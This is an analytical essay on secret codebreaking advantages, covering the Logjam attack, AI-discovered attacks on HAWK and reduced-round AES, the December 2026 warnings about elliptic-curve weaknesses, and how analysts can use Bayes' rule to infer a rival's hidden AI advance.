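Some codebreaking applies much more broadly than breaking Enigma did. The method Malcolm Williamson found at GCHQ, and Diffie and Hellman published, lets two computers agree on a key by exchanging numbers. Both computers calculate with the same large prime number, which does not have to be secret. For years, many servers used one of a few standard primes because programmers thought sharing them was safe.

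*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Logjam, an attack on web connections that use Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The best known way to attack this kind of key exchange begins with a very long computation that depends only on the prime being used. After that, recovering the key of any particular connection that uses the same prime takes comparatively little work. For a 512-bit prime, the researchers completed the long computation in about a week and could then break a connection in about a minute.

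Logjam was an active attack. Few servers would normally choose such a short prime, so the attacker had to interfere with the connection to make them accept one. Adrian and colleagues also considered 1,024-bit primes, which servers were using by choice. An eavesdropper who had done the long computation for one of those primes could read recorded traffic that relied on it, without interfering with the connection.

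"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" (2015) estimated that the initial computation for one 1,024-bit prime would take about 45 million years on a single processor core, and that breaking each connection that uses the prime would then take about 30 days. The initial computation is therefore about 550 million times as much work as breaking one connection. The paper also estimated that a machine with specially built chips could complete the computation for one such prime a year and would cost a few hundred million dollars, which a large intelligence agency could afford.

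Solving the most common prime would have let an eavesdropper passively read connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Solving a second prime would have exposed connections to 66% of servers for a common type of virtual private network, an encrypted link into an organisation's internal network, and to 26% of the servers that administrators controlled remotely through a program called SSH.

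These percentages count servers, not messages. Each connection would also take 30 days of processor time to read, or 82,000 processor-years for a million connections, so an agency would still have had to choose its targets. Adrian and colleagues found that leaked NSA documents about reading virtual private network traffic were consistent with such a break, but the documents do not prove that the agency had one.

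This case fits poorly with claim 3 because the advantage would have been very broad and still silent. An eavesdropper sends nothing to the servers whose traffic it reads, whether there is one server or a hundred thousand. The table compares this advantage with narrower and broader ones.

| Advantage | What it opens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One day's key for one Enigma network | That network's messages for the day | Nothing for messages already recorded, but new settings protect the next day's |
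| The solution to one shared prime | Connections to every server using that prime | Each server's owner switches to another prime or method |
| A codebreaking office | Whatever ciphers its staff can break | Ciphers that are too strong for the staff |
| A general AI system | Ciphers, software flaws, research and much else | Rivals with an equally good system |

Adrian and colleagues recommended moving to elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer form of public-key encryption. Much of the web did so, which made its security depend heavily on a few widely used curves.

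### Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on HAWK and AES

A general AI system can also produce specific codebreaking advantages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes new attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, if anyone builds one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

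Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice could use it in an attack, but nobody had shown whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice until Mythos did. One of its agents dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another working on the same problem found a way to use it. The researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

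Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

The other attack was on a shortened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), probably the most closely studied cipher in the world. In the AES variant that Mythos worked on, the full cipher repeats the same scrambling procedure for ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has, and Mythos attacked a version with seven.

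The best earlier attacks built a huge table of intermediate results and then looked up many candidates in it. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values. Mythos found a way to compute a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is right, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with other improvements it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors. Developing the attack took Mythos about a week and cost roughly $100,000.

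Nobody could carry out the AES attack in practice. It requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

Neither attack would let someone passively decrypt messages, even in principle. Someone who recovers a HAWK key can forge signatures, but gains nothing until they send a forgery to somebody. The AES attack requires getting the target to encrypt messages the attacker chooses. HAWK was also not yet in use, so Anthropic gave up no secret advantage when it told the scheme's designers about the attack in June.

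The results are better evidence that the model can attack different kinds of algorithms. Anthropic reports that the same model broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, with an attack that can recover a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also broke 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent and slightly improved attacks on three other algorithms of quite different designs. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

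People still had to check the results. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm, because anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered the key. Similarly, someone with a secret codebreaking advantage would need few outside experts to confirm an attack that reads real messages, because the decrypted messages would show that it works.

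### The warnings of December 2026

The next discoveries concerned cryptography already in use. The first public hint came from inside OpenAI on 30 November. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". On the same day, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption that would require a quantum computer, and many people later confused the two stories.

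On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint statement. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

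Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice the same day.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, confirmed the discovery on 3 December. It had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, which he would not name (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and expected that only states, not criminals, would be able to exploit the weakness.

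On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice research. Both companies had expected to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from then, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

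### What the weakness would let its owner read

None of these statements named the affected algorithms, but press reports and outside experts soon pointed to elliptic curves. These curves let two computers agree on a key, much as the older method does. Each computer adds a point on the curve to itself a secret number of times, and an eavesdropper who sees the result has to work out that number. On P-256, one of the most common curves, experts had expected this to take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

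If an attack reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. A state could then read selected messages that it had recorded years earlier, without sending anything to anyone. The companies did not publish how many steps their own attack needs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it allows passive decryption yet.

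Whitehouse's remark about states and criminals suggests an attack that is expensive but possible, although he may have been thinking of how the attack could improve. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) thought the break almost certainly did not expose working systems. He later heard from an unnamed source that P-256 was broken in the sense cryptographers use, meaning weaker than expected.

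A practical break of 256-bit curves would affect much more traffic than a solved prime did in 2015. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) lists Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp among the programs that long used these curves by default. But defenders had already begun to replace the curves. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption protected about 70% of British internet traffic, so an eavesdropper would have found less to read each year.

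The case nevertheless weakens claim 1 as well as claim 3. General AI systems that outsiders could not use produced knowledge that, with enough improvement, would have the same effect as a broken cipher. To read messages with it, an owner would need only the attack, computing power and intercepted traffic. Intelligence agencies collect such traffic, but AI companies normally do not.

A general capability also lasts longer than any of its products. Once everyone has replaced elliptic curves, an attack on them will be useful only for decrypting old recorded traffic. The models will still be able to search for weaknesses in the replacements, as Anthropic is already doing in its lattice research. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA wanted a faster move to post-quantum methods, because cryptographers have studied them for less time and AI might find more to attack in them.

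### Two laboratories, weeks apart

The joint statement does not specify whether the companies found the same weakness. In *NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança*, a Portuguese translation of a New York Times report, Volz and Savage (2026) wrote that the companies' findings involved a common internet encryption standard and had caused concern inside the Trump administration. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the Times report, *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), says that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November.

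If that is right, a single company had the advantage to itself for at most two months. Outsiders took years to rediscover GCHQ's public-key methods and about 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. Finding the elliptic-curve weakness probably required an extremely capable model, but at least two companies had one, and each could apply it to the same famous problems.

The word "reproduced" leaves some doubt about how independent the discoveries were. OpenAI's researchers may have known nothing of Anthropic's result, as the companies' word "separately" suggests. They may also have heard that Anthropic had found something in elliptic curves, and so known where to look and that the search was worthwhile. Such a hint would make the case weaker evidence of independent rediscovery. It would still mean that such a secret is hard to keep, because a rival with a similar model would need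 very little information to catch up.

Other developers may catch up too. Schneier expected OpenAI's instruction to its researchers to help for only a few months, until openly available models became as capable. Earlier estimates put those models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, counting from a public release. The models that found the weaknesses were still unreleased, so the delay could be longer, but perhaps not much longer than the companies need to protect their own systems.

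VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described a private effort by the agency to do this, and Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the laboratories halt AI research on cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The government can keep a document describing one attack secret, but others may be able to rediscover the attack with their own general models.

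### A warning that others could interpret

The government's warning named no broken algorithm, but it gave clues about which one might be broken. On the day it appeared, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA had told operators to look for several specific methods, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones. It did not single out RSA, and it still recommended the new post-quantum standards.

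That list was weaker evidence than it looked, because by 2026 the NSA approved none of those methods for its most sensitive networks and might have written much the same list in an ordinary year. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, and that an omitted algorithm is not necessarily insecure.

According to a passage quoted by Schneier, the NSA had begun to accept a widely available method that combines a 256-bit elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm, although it had previously advised against such combinations. This is a better clue because it suggests time pressure; an agency with plenty of time would have had less reason to relax its own rules.

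People interpreted the warning differently. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had told people to "assume anything that uses RSA", while Valsorda pointed to elliptic curves. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell to its lowest price in two years. Within a day, observers therefore knew that something serious had happened and had a good idea where, but they did not know the method or the attack's cost.

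A hostile intelligence service could make the same inference. It would then know which encrypted traffic to record before the owners changed their systems, and which mathematical problem to give to its own AI. Defenders can't avoid this risk entirely, because millions of people have to replace software to fix a weakness in a shared cipher, and they will want to know why they should hurry.

### Why the owners told defenders

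Whoever breaks a cipher that their own side also uses has a reason to disclose the weakness, because a rival could find it too and read their messages. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government use the same public cryptography as everyone else, so they would have run this risk if they had kept quiet. Bletchley Park never had to consider warning anyone about the weaknesses it found in German Enigma traffic, because its own side did not depend on those keys.

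A government might still decide to keep such a break for its spies. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for weighing the value of keeping a flaw secret against the security gained by fixing it. Soghoian considers the procedure unbalanced.

Officials could also have strengthened their own systems without mentioning AI by citing the threat from quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that American rules already required new national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An agency that brought other deadlines forward and cited progress in quantum computing would have attracted some curiosity, but few people would have concluded that an AI system had broken an elliptic curve.

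Wang suspects that something like this had already happened, and that the NSA knew of a weakness in elliptic curves by 2015. That year the agency published a list of approved methods that left out P-256 and kept larger curves. The theory would explain the list, but so would ordinary caution about information that must stay secret for decades. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts against the theory, though an ally might not know everything the NSA knew.

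The December case does not show that concealment would have failed, because the companies reported the weaknesses and the government chose to warn the public. Some information did leak against the companies' wishes. The press learned of Chen's instruction before any official notice, and the Times reported the months in which the weaknesses were found, days after the companies had declined to give exact dates. But the leaked instruction did not reveal that anyone had found a weakness, and the dates came out only after the matter was public. If the companies had given the attack to an intelligence agency and said nothing, there would have been no advisory, and outsiders would probably have learned of the weakness only through a more revealing leak or after another laboratory found and published it.

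## How an observer can infer a hidden AI advance

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had given their cryptographic discoveries to an intelligence agency and told nobody else. An analyst in another country would have had at most indirect signs, such as an unexplained change to a deadline. The analyst could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much such evidence should change their estimate of the probability of a hidden advance.

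### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When new evidence arrives:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

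Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes Cold War research in which CIA analysts tried the method on strategic warning. They judged only the likelihood ratio of each new report, and a computer multiplied the odds by it. If troop movements towards a border were twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the analyst entered a ratio of 2. Some psychologists had found that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at combining them.

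In this invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival state is hiding a major AI advance. Her agency watches for a year. Only the arithmetic carries over to real cases.

### What silence shows

Suppose first that the rival would use the advance conspicuously, for instance in a large campaign of cyberattacks. The agency would notice it 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if there were no advance. The chance of no alarm is therefore 20% with an advance and 90% without one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. If the year passes without an alarm, the analyst should lower her estimate of the probability of an advance from 5% to about 1.2%.

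Suppose the rival would use the advance only to study intercepted messages or speed up its own research, and the agency would notice just 15% of the time. The ratio is 0.85 / 0.9, or about 0.94, and the estimate falls only to 4.7%. Bringing it down to 1.2% would take about 26 years without a sign of the advance, if each year were independent of the others. They probably would not be, because whatever hid the advance one year would tend to hide it the next.

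Silence is therefore good evidence against an active capability that the rival is using widely, but very weak evidence against a passive one. American analysts relied too much on silence in October 1950, when United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea and China had threatened to intervene. Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, recalls that as China failed to react, Washington became more and more convinced that it had missed its chance. The national warning committee said it was increasingly probable that China had decided against open intervention, but within a week American and allied troops met Chinese forces. Grabo thinks China had probably delayed for military reasons, and an army that is still preparing can be hard to distinguish from one that does not intend to intervene.

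A real analyst would not know the detection rate. Epoch AI considered rates anywhere from 10% to 80% plausible for smuggled chips. If the analyst in the example thought detection rates of 80% and 15% were equally likely, her estimate after a silent year should be about 3%.

The rate also depends on what the rival has to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but nobody could rule one out with full confidence. Outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them, and after further tracing perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Failing to find a secret data centre of that size is some evidence that the rival doesn't have one. Hearing nothing about a new training method is much weaker evidence that the rival lacks one, because the method might be running in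 a data centre the analyst already knows about.

A rival's past silence also becomes weaker evidence as time passes. Zlotnick gives the example of Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them at the time had less reason to rely on them later, because governments change their minds. In AI, a year without signs of an advance is no evidence about whether the rival made a discovery last week.

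### Two signs, or one sign twice

Suppose the analyst notices that several of the rival's leading researchers have stopped publishing. She thinks this would happen 40% of the time if the rival were hiding an advance and 10% of the time otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her estimate of the probability of a hidden advance rises from 5% to about 17%, which is still low because her initial estimate was so low.

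A second sign of the same strength, such as a run of unusually skilful computer intrusions, would raise the estimate to about 46% if it were independent of the first. But the estimate would stay at 17% if the second sign were that the same researchers had stopped attending conferences, and a single order from their employer explained both signs.

Often the analyst cannot tell whether the second sign follows from the first. If there is an even chance that it does, her estimate should be about 21%, much closer to the figure for one sign than to the figure for two.

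| What the analyst observes | Probability with a hidden advance | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about a conspicuous advance | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| Silence about a quiet advance | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 4.7% |
| One sign | 40% | 10% | 4 | 17% |
| Two signs with one cause | 40% | 10% | 4 | 17% |
| Two signs, with an even chance that the second follows from the first | 28% | 5.5% | 5.1 | 21% |
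| Two independent signs | 16% | 1% | 16 | 46% |

The cryptography warnings of December 2026 came from two governments, but Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States. Martin adds that when Ollie Whitehouse was asked who had made the discovery, he referred the question to the NSA. If British mathematicians had checked the attack, their confirmation was good evidence that it worked, but not that Britain had discovered it independently.

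Analysts can also disagree because they started from different estimates. A colleague who started at 20% would reach 80% after the same two independent signs. Zlotnick accepts that a starting estimate is unavoidable, and for something as new as a hidden AI advance there is little history to base one on.

### Ordinary explanations

The likelihood ratio depends on how well ordinary causes explain the evidence, and that can change. Zlotnick describes a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The threats had already persuaded the analyst that the large country would at least apply strong pressure, and troops at the border fitted a bluff almost as well as an invasion. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the troop movement barely changed the odds of an invasion, though with hindsight it looks like clear evidence of one.

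Fast public progress in AI has a similar effect. Suppose better public models triple the chance of seeing a run of skilful intrusions without a hidden advance, to 30%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.3, and seeing such a run raises the analyst's estimate from 5% to only 6.6%, instead of 17%.

Surprising progress by a rival has several possible explanations. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had come closer to the best American models "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". A secret algorithmic advance could explain this, but so could more ordinary methods. The Japanese company Sakana AI had launched a system that switches between publicly available models, and Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook,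 told Axios it was quite possible that China had very good systems in private. His caution is reasonable, but it would be equally reasonable if China had no such systems.

People can also hold theories that fit almost any evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about whether AI will automate AI research. Some participants expected rapid acceleration and others an early plateau, and each side had assumptions that could explain away contrary results. If AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a fundamental limit and the other saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. In Bayesian terms, evidence that both sides expect has a likelihood ratio near 1. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, and that a huge acceleration could happen inside companies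 with few visible effects until they began using the resulting systems outside.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and whom they hire and lay off. Hiring may change too late to help, since AI systems could sideline human researchers before the company adjusts its staff. Outsiders can also misread the clues they see, as they did with the DES tables.

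### Forecasts of public progress

An analyst can recognise unusual progress only if she knows roughly what ordinary progress looks like. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

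Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem in September 2026.

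Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's forecasts also improved after 2025. Todd had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and had guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

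Forecasts that underestimate the pace of AI progress can mislead an analyst in two opposite ways. She may suspect a secret method when a rival's new model is far better than she expected, even though the whole field has moved just as fast. Or she may decide that a capability is ten years away and not look for it.

Todd's scores and the Axios report both concern public progress, which people can follow by testing each new model. Forecasters could check their predictions against new test results every few months and were still often wrong. An analyst estimating a rival's hidden progress has no such results to check against. OpenAI's faster pretraining stayed hidden for nine months even though the company was selling its products.

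### Continuity and false alarms

Analysts have good reason to expect little change because, as Zlotnick says, next week's situation is usually about the same as today's. A forecaster who always predicts no change will nearly always be right, but will miss every surprise. The habit becomes dangerous when nobody checks the assumption behind it. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reports that in the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and they rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it. An assumption that a major AI advance needs a giant new data centre could become entrenched in the same way.

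A rival can exploit these habits by hiding real signs, which lowers the detection rate, or by planting false ones, which makes real alarms less convincing. In the example, an alarm from the agency that detects 80% of conspicuous advances should raise the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 30%. If planted stories increased the false alarm rate from 10% to 40%, the same alarm would raise the estimate only to 9.5%.

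Something like this may have happened before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950. Grabo writes that for at least a year, analysts had received about one report a month predicting an attack on a particular date. They gave the one for June no more weight than the rest. Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted most or all of the reports, though nobody can know.

False alarms can be accidental. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that viral rumours about AI breaking encryption had proved overblown shortly before the NSA issued its warning on 2 December. The agency did not say whether the companies' private disclosures went beyond what was already public. After the rumours, a reader could easily have dismissed the NSA's warning as another false alarm, although it was real.

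### From a trace to a warning

Davis stresses that strategic warning depends on officials as well as analysts, so finding a sign of a hidden advance is not enough. Suppose a sign appears twelve months before the rival can use its advance. If analysts take four months to understand it and officials take another three to believe them, the government has five months left to respond. If the response takes nine months, the warning has failed, even though the analysts were right. If the advance speeds up the rival's own research, the rival's lead grows during the seven months of analysis and debate.

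Evidence does not necessarily improve as an event approaches. Grabo explains that the most visible preparations for an attack, such as moving troops and supplies, often happen weeks or months beforehand. The last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, are much easier to hide, so an observer may see a lull. Similarly, outsiders may watch a data centre go up for a year, then see nothing new while its owner trains and uses a far better system inside.

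Waiting for certainty is therefore risky, but so is warning too early. Colonel Hans Oster of German counterintelligence told the Dutch nearly every date that Hitler set for invading them in 1939 and 1940. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack in the west 29 times, so Oster's accurate reports looked like false alarms. Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May 1940, and the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. A single early warning can also fail because busy officials forget it. *On Warning*, a CIA article, argues that officials have not effectively been warned unless someone has told them recently and forcefully.

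Officials can respond faster if they decide beforehand what they would do at each level of suspicion. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at a 17% chance of a hidden advance but not at 5%. Davis cites a 1996 working group that judged warning by whether the country was at the right level of readiness, not by whether an attack came as a surprise.

Replacing vulnerable encryption is an unusually easy precaution to justify because it also protects against future quantum computers. A government that suspects a rival has a general AI lead could race to catch up or try to sabotage the rival's project, but if the chance of such a lead is one in six, the government would probably be responding to a lead that does not exist.
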